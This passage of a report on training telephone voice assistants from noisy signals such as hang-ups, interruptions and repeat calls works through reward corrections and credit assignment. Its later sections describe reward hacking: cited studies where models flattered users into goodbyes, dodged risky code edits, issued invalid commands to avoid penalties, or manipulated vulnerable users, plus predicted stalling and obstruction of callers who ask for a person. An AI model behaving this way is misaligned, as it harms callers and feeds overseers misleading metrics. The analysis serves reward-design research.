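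These corrections are only as good as the delay model. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimates delays without assuming that they follow an exponential curve or any other fixed formula. Repeat calls may need the same flexibility, since people can't reach a line that closes at weekends, and many who expect a parcel on Tuesday will ring on Wednesday if it hasn't arrived. The developer should include the day of the week and any promised date in the model. Without the promised date, a reply promising delivery "next Tuesday" will look better in its first few days than one promising it "tomorrow", because callers told "next Tuesday" don't yet have a reason to complain.

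A new version of the assistant can also change how long callers wait before calling again, as the T-Tech figures may show. A developer who corrects the new version's results with the old version's delays could mistake later repeat calls for fewer repeat calls. The developer can detect this by tracking some calls from each version for the full window.

Stoianov and colleagues monitored repeat contact but did not include it in their agent's training reward. The reward mainly measured whether the records the agent retrieved supported its statements, and whether those statements covered verified facts from a human operator's reply. This reward is available immediately, but it can't capture whether the customer contacts the service again.

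### Comparisons with surveys and expert review

SQM Group claims that first-call resolution rates from companies' internal counts are 10% to 20% higher than those from surveys after the call. Internal counts are plausibly too high because they miss people who give up or use a different phone or channel. But SQM sells the surveys it favours, and the people who answer them may not be typical.

Published averages don't settle the question, because they come from different groups of people and use different definitions of resolution. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) cites SQM surveys at more than 500 North American call centres, which found an average resolution rate of 69%, and a rate 14% lower for transferred contacts. Companies surveyed for a book that Tethr, another vendor, describes on its blog said they resolved about 76% of issues. In Avaya's *AI's Real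 Promise*, a September 2026 survey covering both human and automated service, half of US consumers said the first interaction had resolved their most recent issue.

The T-Tech trial is more informative because it applied several measures to the same two systems. Experts reviewed 747 interactions without knowing which system had handled each one, and found at least one error in 25.9% of the older bot's and 9.3% of the new agent's. Repeat contact within five days fell much less, from 42.7% to 39.8%. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant and no more than about one conversation in ten had a rating.

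These results don't necessarily conflict. The experts judged what the system did, while a customer may come back because a bonus is late or they have a new question. But a developer with only one of the three measures could have concluded that the new agent was far better, slightly better or no better, depending on the measure. The trial also compares averages, so it doesn't show how often an expert's judgment matches the repeat-contact label for the same conversation. A developer needs that conversation-level comparison to replace the invented 6% and 45% with measured figures.

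In the trial, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human (the containment rate), but customers made contact again within five days after 39.8% of conversations. If both percentages cover the same conversations, they add up to 120.6%, so at least 20.6% of conversations were contained and still followed by another contact. Some of those customers probably had a new problem, but the containment rate counts all of these conversations as successes.

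Other companies have published less. The bank Nubank tested an agent for customers with overdue loans. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-point gain in the agent's customer-satisfaction score, but says only that the agent's return rate "moved favorably", without giving a figure or time window.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service roles. Siddiqui and Perera write that the staff union then reported rising call volumes, and that the bank reversed the decision in August. Repeat calls or new demand could explain such a rise, and total call volume isn't enough to distinguish them.

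Siddiqui and Perera also asked ten language models to forecast what would happen if a simulated bank introduced a voice agent. The models overestimated the increase in repeat contacts about fivefold. The correct answer came from a simulator in which the researchers had assumed how a voice agent changes the chance of a repeat contact, so the result is weak evidence of how many customers of a real bank would have to call again.

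## Turning uncertain signals into a reward

Even after checking recordings and waiting for repeat calls, a developer can often only estimate the probability that a call went well. Ruth's and Owen's calls each had an 85% chance of being resolved, but only Ruth's was. The developer still has to give each call a numerical reward before training on it.

### Four ways to score the same hang-ups

Take the 1,000 parcel-line calls from the hang-up example, of which 700 were resolved: 85% of the 410 where the caller hung up just after the answer, 13% of the 104 where it was just after a reprompt, and 69% of the other 486. If a resolved call is worth +1 and an unresolved one −1, the true average is 0.40. The developer has four ways to score these calls without knowing which ones were resolved:

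- Give every hang-up a fixed penalty of −1 and every other ending zero.
- Give each call its expected reward. If p is the chance that the call was resolved, this is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The developer can estimate p from an audit or from repeat calls.
- Label a hang-up after a reprompt as bad and every other ending as good, then correct the scores for the known error rates of those labels. (The next part derives the correction.)
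- Score hang-ups after an answer as +1 and hang-ups after a reprompt as −1, and leave the other endings out.

Suppose a faulty update cuts the share of resolved calls to 30%, but within each group, resolved and unresolved, callers still hang up at the same points as before. The true average falls to −0.40. The table shows the average each method would give, using scores set before the update.

| Method | Hang-up after the answer | Hang-up after a reprompt | Other ending | Average before the update | Average after it |
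|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Expected reward | +0.71 | −0.73 | +0.38 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Noise correction | +1.14 | −6.00 | +1.14 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Ambiguous calls left out | +1 | −1 | None | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The fixed penalty misses the fault completely, because the update replaces satisfied callers who hang up with dissatisfied ones who do the same.

The expected reward is accurate before the update but reflects only a fifth of the fall afterwards. Its probabilities are based on the line still resolving 70% of calls, so Owen's kind of hang-up keeps its high score even after becoming much more common. Training also changes the assistant, so the developer has to re-estimate the probabilities during training.

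Noise correction gives both averages correctly because it uses only the chance of each label given the true outcome, and the example holds those chances constant. It is less precise than using expected rewards because a few calls with a score of −6 can move the average a long way. Estimating the first average to within 0.1 takes about 1,800 calls with corrected scores and fewer than 70 with expected rewards. But much of the expected reward's precision comes from assuming the old resolution rate.

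Leaving calls out is safest when the reason is unrelated to the reply, as when a passing lorry sets off the speech detector. It can mislead when one reply produces more ambiguous calls than another. Suppose two wordings each fail 30 callers in 100. With the first, 25 of the 30 hang up after a reprompt and five leave ambiguously. With the second, five hang up after a reprompt and 25 leave ambiguously. If 50 of the 70 satisfied callers count as clear successes with either wording, the first averages (50 − 25) ÷ 75 = 0.33 and the second (50 − 5) ÷ 55 = 0.82, although they are equally good. The developer should check how many calls each wording leaves unscored before comparing the averages.

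### Correcting for known noise rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), Wang, Liu and Li replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, a number chosen so that labelling errors cancel out on average.

Suppose the true reward is +1 for a good reply and −1 for a bad one. The log wrongly labels 30% of good replies as bad, and 10% of bad replies as good. These two percentages are the noise rates. Let a be the corrected score for a reply labelled good, and b the corrected score for a reply labelled bad. A good reply should average +1 and a bad one −1, so

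0.7a + 0.3b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = −1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6(a − b) = 2, so a − b is about 3.33. The first equation is the same as a − 0.3(a − b) = 1, so a = 2.0 and b = 2.0 − 3.33 = −1.33.

More generally, if e₁ is the noise rate for good replies and e₂ the rate for bad ones, then

a = (1 + e₁ − e₂) ÷ (1 − e₁ − e₂)

b = −(1 − e₁ + e₂) ÷ (1 − e₁ − e₂).

In the hang-up example, e₁ is 2% and e₂ is 70%, which gives the scores of 1.14 and −6 in the table. As the sum of the two rates approaches 100%, the corrected scores grow without limit because the label carries less information about the reply. At exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible.

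A reward with more than two values needs more error rates. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) puts them in a table, called a confusion matrix, that lists the chance of observing each value given each true value. For continuous rewards, it divides the range into equal intervals. Wang, Liu and Li point out that finer intervals lose less detail but require learning a bigger table. A five-point rating has 20 separate error rates, since each of the table's five rows must add up to 100%.

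If the noise rates are the same for every reply, the correction shifts and stretches the reward scale without changing which reply scores highest. In the first example, an observed reward r becomes (r + 0.2) ÷ 0.6. The change in scale matters when the developer adds another term to the reward. Suppose one reply is good for 80% of callers and another for 60%, so their true averages are 0.6 and 0.2. The uncorrected averages are 0.16 and −0.08, which shrinks the better reply's lead from 0.4 to 0.24. If the better reply takes longer and the developer subtracts 0.3 for the extra time, it still scores higher than the other reply with the correction, but lower without it.

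### When one average rate is wrong for every reply

The correction fails if noise rates differ between replies and the developer uses one average for all of them. Suppose the developer tests a short and a long version of a reply and labels every cut-off reply as bad. Satisfied callers have more time to cut off the long version after hearing what they need, so the developer labels 40% of its good uses as bad, compared with 20% for the short version. The average is 30%. For both versions, the developer labels 10% of bad uses as good.

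| Version | Good for | True average | Corrected with the average rate | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% of callers | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Long | 80% of callers | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With the average rate, the worse version wins by 0.30. Without any correction it would have won by only 0.18, because the correction stretches the error along with everything else. (The next section covers what training on such a reward does to an assistant's replies.)

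Separate rates solve the problem in this example, but the developer has to audit each version. An assistant that generates each reply from scratch has no fixed list of versions, so the developer would have to estimate how the rates vary with factors such as reply length, type of request and background noise. If training produces replies longer or shorter than any in the audit, those estimates may no longer apply.

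### Learning what the feedback means without labels

Audits are expensive, and Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* whether a system could work out what feedback means without any labelled examples. One of their motivating cases is a smart speaker that learns how a particular user shows pleasure or annoyance.

The system chooses an action, such as a reply, and observes the feedback but no reward. It learns two things together: a policy for choosing replies, and a reward decoder that turns feedback into a score between 0 and 1. Simply maximising the decoded score wouldn't work, because a decoder could give everything a 1. The method therefore maximises the policy's lead over a policy known to be poor, such as one that picks replies at random. That lead equals

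(V − V₀) × D,

where V is the share of the policy's replies that are truly good, V₀ is the share for the random policy, and D is how much higher the decoder scores the feedback on good replies than on bad ones.

The formula has a second, unwanted solution. If the policy is worse than random and the decoder inverts the feedback, both factors are negative and their product is positive. Suppose random replies are good 20% of the time, the best policy is good 90% of the time, and D is 0.8. The right solution scores (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.56. A policy that never gives a good reply, paired with an inverted decoder, scores (0 − 0.2) × (−0.8) = 0.16, so the system picks the right solution. If random replies were good half the time, the right solution would score 0.32 and the inverted one 0.40, so the system would learn to give bad replies and treat callers' annoyance as approval.

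Xie and colleagues prove that their method works under three assumptions, all of which cause difficulty on a telephone line:

1. The feedback contains information about the hidden reward. Ruth's and Owen's first calls produced the same feedback, so no decoder could separate them.
2. Once the reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the reply or the situation. This makes the decoder's mistakes affect every policy equally. Real callers break the assumption whenever they interrupt long replies more often than short ones of the same quality.
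3. Random actions are mostly bad. That is probably true of random replies, but a company can't reasonably give them to real customers to collect the data.

The second assumption fails when replies differ in the ways that make an average noise rate unreliable. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes it by letting the feedback depend on the action as well as the hidden reward. A decoder could then account for the length of a reply. The feedback still can't depend on the situation in any other way, so the method doesn't cover regulars like Joan, who interrupt more than most callers.

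Besides the proofs, the 2021 paper reports only proof-of-concept experiments, so its approach is a way to think about unlabelled feedback and should not replace an audit.

### Which reply gets the score

A hang-up is evidence about how a whole call went, but training adjusts individual replies. The developer has to decide how much of the call's score to assign to each reply, a problem known as credit assignment.

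Suppose Nadia calls to change the address on a parcel. The assistant mishears her tracking number and describes somebody else's delivery. It apologises, asks for the number again, then for her postcode, and she hangs up. The developer has decided to give the call a reward of −1.

| Reply | All on the last reply | Equal shares | Discounted by 10% per reply | All on the likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
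| 1. Greeting | 0 | −0.20 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 2. Asks for the tracking number | 0 | −0.20 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 3. Describes the wrong parcel | 0 | −0.20 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 4. Apologises and asks again | 0 | −0.20 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 5. Asks for the postcode | −1 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0 |

Putting the whole penalty on the last reply is simple, but in Nadia's call it penalizes the postcode question, which was reasonable. It would also have penalized a reasonable question in the AT&T call about a wrong number. Discounting, a standard method in reinforcement learning, spreads the penalty back through the call and shrinks it with each earlier reply, on the assumption that recent replies matter more. The postcode question still gets the heaviest penalty.

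Splitting the penalty equally among replies also penalises the greeting, but much of the error averages out over many calls. Suppose every call has five replies, each reply gets −0.2 when the call ends in a bad hang-up, and the third reply describes the wrong parcel in 10% of calls. If 60% of those calls end in a bad hang-up, compared with 10% of the rest, describing the wrong parcel averages −0.12 and describing the right one averages −0.02. The greeting averages −0.03, but if the assistant has only one greeting, the penalty can't shift it towards another. The assistant does learn to avoid describing the wrong parcel, though it needs many calls to do so.

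Tracing the penalty to its cause takes far fewer calls, but if the developer makes the same tracing mistake every time, more data won't help. When the cause is unclear, the developer can split the penalty among the possible causes according to their probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Nadia left because of the wrong parcel, a 20% chance that it was the postcode question, and a 10% chance that somebody came to her door. Reply 3 then gets −0.7, reply 5 gets −0.2, and the remaining −0.1 isn't assigned to any reply.

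The same question arises within a single reply with full-duplex models, because they commit to each short block of speech before generating the next. Arora and colleagues apply one preference to the whole reply. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its blocks, so training on the sum affects every block without separate scores. The drawback is that a good opening and a poor ending in the same reply receive the same preference.

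Arora and colleagues also compare replies on each quality separately. When they compare two replies for sound quality, intelligibility or emotion, both replies have the same words, so the resulting preference can't reward a change in content. Training on a single quality mainly improved that quality, while training on all of them together improved both the content and how natural the replies sounded.

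### Interruptions as a sign of annoyance

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) describes an early attempt to train a dialogue system partly on interruptions. Shi and Yu used recorded calls to a bus information line, where callers interrupted in 4,896 of 14,860 utterances. Annotators listened to the 517 caller turns in 50 of the calls and marked the caller's feelings in each turn as negative, neutral or positive. They marked 253 turns as negative and only 10 as positive.

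Shi and Yu then trained a classifier to predict these marks. Of the eight features it took from the course of the dialogue, the number of interruptions so far was the most useful, followed by whether the caller was interrupting now, then button presses and repeated questions. Together, the dialogue features gave an F1 of 0.596, lower than the caller's words (0.664) or the sound of the caller's voice (0.635). Combining all three gave 0.686.

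Interruptions like Joan's can be harmless even if a higher running total of interruptions during a call is associated with a bad mood on average. The total may also reflect noise and poor speech recognition. Shi and Yu observed that users, especially repeat users, tend to interrupt long, detailed replies.

They next trained a policy on simulated callers, who had to give a departure point, a destination and a time. To simulate a caller's feelings, they looked for a moment in the real calls with a similar history, such as the same number of requests for the destination, and used the real caller's behaviour there. They found matches for only 36% of turns. The reward for each turn was the sum of −5 times the predicted probability of negative feeling, −1 times that of neutral feeling and +10 times that of positive feeling.

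| Reward | Simulated calls that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Baseline: +20 for success, −10 for failure, −1 for every other turn | 92.4% |
| Sentiment added, with a random real turn where none matched | 93.8% |
| Sentiment added, with −2.5 for a repeated question where none matched | 94.1% |
| The same, with a further −1 for an interruption | 94.3% |

All three sentiment rewards did significantly better than the baseline and shortened the calls. The last gain, from 94.1% to 94.3%, was not significant. Shi and Yu suggest that the interruption penalty was too small and too rare to matter, since interruptions occurred in only 7.5% of turns.

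The experiment gives little support for training on interruptions alone. Every version also gave 20 points for success, so it would have taken 20 interruptions to cancel out the reward for one successful call. Raising the penalty for repeated questions from 5 to 10 cut the success rate sharply, which suggests that a behavioural penalty can do harm once it competes with the goal of completing the task. The simulated callers also kept the same goal throughout, so the experiment couldn't show how real people would react to the new policy.

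The measure of success was also generous. In one of Shi and Yu's sample dialogues, the system completes its search without finding a bus that matches the caller's request, and still earns the full 20 points for telling the caller so.

### A score for the whole call

Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, rewarded the quality of the whole interaction in place of task success. His argument is practical. A developer can check success only when the caller's goal is known in advance, as it is with simulated or paid callers, and asking real callers whether they succeeded is intrusive. He therefore used the 1-to-5 expert ratings from the Let's Go bus line. If q is the rating at the end of a call with T turns, then

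reward = 5(q − 1) − T.

The standard alternative, a success reward, is 20 − T for a successful call and −T for a failed one, where T is the number of turns. In a six-turn call, the quality reward is 14 for a rating of 5, 4 for a rating of 3 and −6 for a rating of 1. The success reward can only be 14 or −6.

In training, a neural network estimates q from the speech recogniser's status and confidence, the type of system reply and whether the system has repeated a question. Because the network has no information about the caller's goal, it is easy to move to a new task, but it could also give a high score to a smooth call about the wrong thing, like AT&T's wrong-task calls.

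The network's average recall across the five ratings was 0.75 when parts of the same call appeared in both training and test data. It fell to 0.54 when Ultes put each call entirely in one set or the other, compared with 0.69 for humans. The network's rating was within one point of the right one 94% of the time, but a one-point error changes the reward by 5, the same amount as five extra turns.

Ultes trained on the bus calls and tested the reward in simulated conversations about restaurants, hotels and laptops. Policies trained on this reward succeeded about as often as policies trained on task success, had higher estimated satisfaction and handled noise better. The satisfaction figures came from the quality estimators, not from people, so a policy that had learned to exploit an estimator's mistakes could also have scored well. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021)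 reports that a reward from a different satisfaction network greatly improved task success, which is at least measured separately from the reward.

### Separating timing from content

A reply can have the right words but come at the wrong moment. If one score covers both wording and timing, a well-phrased answer that starts while the caller is still speaking may get a low score, and training may change its wording.

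*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes audio from both sides of a conversation and writes two analyses. The first covers whether the content makes sense in context. The second covers timing, including whether the system spoke during the user's pause, stopped when the user only said "uh-huh", ignored an interruption or left a long gap. The model then gives a single score, which is 1 only if both content and timing are acceptable.

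A developer can see what went wrong from the separate analyses, but a policy trained on the final score would get the same zero for a wrong answer as for a late one. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work turn the analyses into separate rewards.

On synthetic test dialogues like those it had trained on, the model matched the correct label 98.5% of the time. On 44 real conversations between people and commercial voice systems, it matched human annotators 77% of the time, compared with 68% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash without special training. With so few conversations, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. A version trained without real data matched the annotators only 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues haven't yet used the model as a reward in live training.

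Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train only the decisions about when to speak. Their method, DuplexPO, works in four steps:

1. It takes recorded conversations between people and cuts out short windows around changes of speaker, backchannels and interruptions.
2. The model receives the conversation up to the start of a window and generates several possible continuations.
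3. A formula scores each continuation on its timing. Starting to speak at the same moment as the person in the recording earns the most, and the score falls away on either side along a bell curve. Talking on after an interruption costs more the longer it lasts.
4. Training favours the continuations that beat the average for their window, and changes only the model's choices inside the window. A further penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

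If the bell curve had a width of half a second (an invented value), starting half a second off would earn 0.61 of the full score and starting one second off would earn 0.14. Because the score applies to one short window, there is little doubt about which decision led to it.

On recorded telephone conversations, DuplexPO raised the share of turns in which the model stopped speaking when it should from 92.1% to 98.7%. For backchannels, the share rose from 57.1% to 100%. Ordinary training on natural conversations, without a reward, lowered the first figure to 78.9% and left the second unchanged. The model's scores on question answering, reasoning and instruction following rose slightly after DuplexPO.

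DuplexPO treats an interruption only as a cue to stop talking and doesn't use it to judge the reply. It therefore doesn't need to know why the caller interrupted, but it can't teach the assistant what to say differently. It also judges the assistant's timing against the recorded person's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good timing varies between speakers, languages and settings, and that training on short windows may miss effects later in a conversation.

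The last design makes the feedback itself clearer. *Tap-to-Adapt* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) gives users a touchscreen alongside a voice assistant. Every 0.2 seconds, a model uses the last 15 seconds of sound to decide whether the assistant should respond. If the assistant stays silent when the user wants a response, the user taps to start it, and the model learns to treat that moment as a positive example. If the assistant responds when it shouldn't, the user taps to stop it, which creates a negative example.

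Twenty people aged 18 to 30 used the system for 80 minutes each and produced 2,478 labelled examples. They needed to tap significantly less often by the end. Some of that improvement came from participants adjusting their speaking rate and pauses to suit the assistant.

A tap is much easier to interpret than a barge-in, though it too shows only that the timing was wrong, not whether the answer was good. The absence of a tap is a less reliable signal. To build a larger set of 17,416 examples, He and colleagues counted a response as well timed if the user didn't interrupt it. But they also found that some participants stopped speaking and waited when the assistant came in too early, and others waited when it was late. This method would therefore count a patient user's mistimed responses as successes. A phone system that scored every uninterrupted reply as good would make the same mistake with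 callers too polite to interrupt.

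## How misread signals teach short, evasive or prolonged replies

A developer who scores every uninterrupted reply as good will mislabel some calls, but these errors don't always change what the assistant learns. Errors that are equally common for all replies slow training but usually don't change which reply the assistant learns to prefer. If errors are more common for one reply than another, the assistant can learn to prefer the worse one.

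### When errors slow learning and when they redirect it

Suppose a full answer resolves 80% of calls and a vague one 50%. If the log mislabels 30% of resolved calls and 10% of unresolved ones for both kinds of answer, the full answer appears to succeed in 58% of calls and the vague one in 40%. The full answer still scores higher, but detecting the smaller gap with 80% probability takes about 120 calls per answer instead of 40.

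Now suppose satisfied callers often cut off the full answer, so the log mislabels 50% of the full answer's resolved calls as failures, but only 10% of the vague answer's. The full answer then appears to succeed in 42% of calls and the vague one in 50%. The worse reply ranks higher, as in the earlier comparison of a short and a long version, and collecting more calls would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

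### A vague answer that beats a full one

A developer can score resolutions as well as interruptions, but the balance between them then decides which answer wins. Let the full answer last 12 seconds and the vague one four. If callers interrupt at 3% per second, they cut off 30.2% of the full answers and 11.3% of the vague ones. Each interruption costs one point and each resolved call earns R points, so the average rewards are

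full answer: 0.80R − 0.302

vague answer: 0.50R − 0.113.

The full answer wins only if 0.30R is more than 0.189, which means that R has to exceed 0.63.

| Points for a resolved call | Full answer | Vague answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.302 | −0.113 | Vague |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.137 | Vague |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.387 | Full |
| 10 | 7.698 | 4.887 | Full |

If the developer doesn't score resolution, R is zero and the vague answer always gets the higher reward at these interruption rates. The two answers would earn the same reward only if callers interrupted the vague one three times as readily, at 9% per second.

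Most developers would value a resolved call at more than 0.63 of an interruption, but the threshold is higher for details that few callers need. Suppose the full answer includes a two-second sentence that one caller in 100 needs to resolve their call. Dropping it shortens the reply to 10 seconds and cuts interruptions by 4.3 points, so training will remove it unless R is above 4.3. Training can remove several such sentences, one at a time, and leave the main answer intact.

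Counting interruptions per second doesn't solve the problem, because a good answer gives callers a reason to interrupt. In the clustered version of Ruth's reply 4, callers interrupted at 1% per second until they had the delivery time and at 4.9% afterwards. A vague reply of the same length never gives them what they rang for, so their rate might stay at 1% throughout. They would then cut off 11.3% of the vague replies and 30% of the useful ones, although both last 12 seconds. (Some callers would interrupt the vague reply to complain, which would narrow the difference.)

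The threshold also assumes that the developer knows which calls were resolved. Suppose the developer instead counts a call as resolved if the caller doesn't ring again. With the invented rates from the repeat-call example, 6% of callers with resolved calls ring again, as do 45% of the others. The full answer then appears to resolve 86.2% of calls and the vague one 74.5%. This reduces the gap from 30 points to 11.7 but leaves the difference in interruptions unchanged, so R now has to exceed 1.62. Errors in the repeat-call measure alone would still leave the full answer ahead, but combining that measure with the biased interruption measure can make the vague answer score higher.

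The outcome is worse if the vague answer also discourages people from ringing back. Someone who hears only that "refunds depend on the terms" may conclude that the company won't help. If fewer than about 22% of the vague answer's unresolved callers ring again, it also scores better on repeat calls, and no value of R can make the full answer score higher overall.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. Full training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(Δ ÷ β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, assuming the most common form of that penalty. If an assistant originally gives the vague answer in 10% of calls, the reward counts only interruptions, and β is 0.05, the odds of the vague answer rise about 44-fold, so the assistant gives it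 in 83% of calls. The share of calls with interruptions falls from 28% to 15%, and the share resolved falls from 77% to 55%.

### What each misreading teaches

| The developer assumes that | The assistant can raise its reward by | Callers get |
|---|---|---|
| An interruption means annoyance | Saying less, and leaving out details that prompt callers to speak | Short, vague replies |
| A hang-up means failure | Holding the answer back until just before it closes the call | Stalling |
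| A hang-up means success | Sounding finished as early as possible | Pressure to get off the line |
| A request for a human means failure | Making the request hard to state, or not acting on it | Obstruction |

Stalling can raise the reward because people like Ruth hang up once they have their answer. In the hang-up example, a penalty of one point per hang-up gives an average reward of −0.51, and 410 of the 1,000 callers left just after the answer. Suppose the assistant offers text alerts and a survey first, then gives the delivery time just before ending the call. Those 410 calls no longer count as hang-ups, so even if 50 other callers lose patience and leave without an answer, the average rises to −0.15.

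Rewarding hang-ups instead of penalizing them teaches the assistant to cut calls short rather than stall. If a hang-up after an answer earns a point, the assistant scores best with replies that sound final, such as "You'll find that on our website. Goodbye." The developer still has to know which hang-ups were good, because changing the sign of the reward doesn't distinguish them from the bad ones.

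Obstruction can be mild in any one call. Suppose 300 of 1,000 callers ask for a person, and the assistant responds to each with one more question. If 60 of them hang up instead of answering, containment rises from 70% to 76% even though no more calls are resolved. The assistant can do this without refusing anybody. It can mention a long queue, ask for an account number again or offer to "try one more thing", and training will favour whichever phrase makes the most callers give up.

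### What models trained on user feedback have learned

Researchers have found similar behaviours in chatbots and coding assistants. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot Meta had released to the public. For one of their signals, they labelled a reply good if the user wrote back and bad if the user left. A developer who treats hang-ups as failures would label calls the same way. They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to pick, from 20 candidate replies, the one most likely to get a response.

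Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Off-topic replies and requests for information also became more common. People who compared the old and new replies did not prefer the new ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected replies provoked users into answering once more. A language model judged 200 replies per system for these behaviours, so the two increases amount to 15 and 7 replies, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance. The classifier only chose among replies BlenderBot had already produced, and training BlenderBot itself on the signal could have increased these behaviours further.

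A spoken model can become long-winded when training penalises silence. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) collected live conversations between the public and Moshi, a spoken dialogue model. A language model and an automatic timing check flagged replies that were wrong, cut the user off or came too late. The researchers then paired each flagged reply with a corrected version, labelled as the preferred one.

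| Training pairs | Words before the model falls silent | Average score on spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 20.8 | 36.1 |
| Moshi stays silent when it should answer | 88.5 | 39.4 |
| The same, plus Moshi cuts the user off | 87.0 | 39.6 |
| Final mix, with fewer pairs about silence | 51.4 | 39.2 |

Training pairs that penalised silence more than quadrupled the amount the model spoke. They also improved its answers, so the extra speech wasn't all padding. Adding pairs that penalised interruptions by the model hardly reduced the amount of speech, perhaps because there were over four times as many pairs about silence. When Wu and colleagues used the final mix on a version of Moshi with another voice, its word count rose from 19.3 to 91.3. The amount of speech therefore depends heavily on the balance of the training data, and results from one voice may not carry over to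 another. But software produced the labels by examining the conversations, and nobody's hang-up or interruption served directly as a reward.

The closest parallel to counting a hang-up as success comes from Meta's text assistant. Its users can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to any message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the assistant on the public, each with at least a million prompts.

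| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained versions tended to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One greeted a user by saying it had been nice chatting. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user whose messages made no sense.

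That version gained about 280 hearts and 20,800 additional goodbyes per million replies. Its average reply was only 2% shorter than the baseline's, because Han and colleagues had made sure their reward model didn't favour long or short replies. An assistant can therefore hurry people away without giving much shorter replies, and a developer who monitors only reply length wouldn't notice.

Training can also teach a system to avoid any action that might earn a penalty. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trained a coding assistant on its users' responses, sometimes producing a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the assistant made to users' code. The assistant learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't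 written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the assistant and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of edits would have dropped steeply. A parcel assistant penalized for interrupted answers could similarly learn to ask for one more detail whenever a question looks hard.

Cursor's assistant exploited another gap in its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command to a software tool. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, the assistant began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A developer of a telephone assistant creates the same gap by leaving ambiguous calls out of the reward, because the assistant could learn to make its failures ambiguous. For example, it could end a failed call with "I've noted that for you", after which a hang-up could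 mean either that the caller was satisfied or that they had given up.

### Penalties for correct but unwelcome answers

People react to more than a reply's length. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of text chats and found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised a chatbot for going along with improper requests. Han and colleagues found the same bias in their reward model, which sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped little, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

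The equivalent on the parcel line is correct bad news. Suppose Amir rings after his refund deadline has passed. "I'm sorry, it's too late to claim" is accurate and complete, but he may well talk over it, demand a person or hang up. "Your claim may take some time to review" would get a calmer reaction, at least on that call. A reward based on his reaction would favour the misleading reply, even if both replies were the same length and the system recognised every word he said.

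The reactions of some callers are also easier to exploit. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A telephone assistant with access to callers' histories might learn to obstruct only the people who give up easily. If they were 2% of callers, the average over all calls would barely change.

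### From text chat to telephone calls

A search of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that trained a telephone assistant on real callers' interruptions or hang-ups and reported how its replies changed. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. Shi and Yu's interruption penalty, the nearest earlier attempt, used simulated callers. Recent work on spoken models mostly doesn't use callers' reactions either. *CharDuplex* (2026) trains a speech model to stay in character, using one language model to play the user and compute the reward in simulated conversations of up to 41.6 seconds. Arora and colleagues also rely on AI feedback, and Li and colleagues use an AI judge instructed to assess timing and ignore the quality of the answer. For telephone calls, the table of learned behaviours is therefore a set of predictions.

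The text studies support those predictions in one respect, because they show that training finds whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour the developers never considered. This tendency depends on how the reward works and has little to do with whether people type or speak.

They can't show how strong each effect would be on a call, for several reasons:

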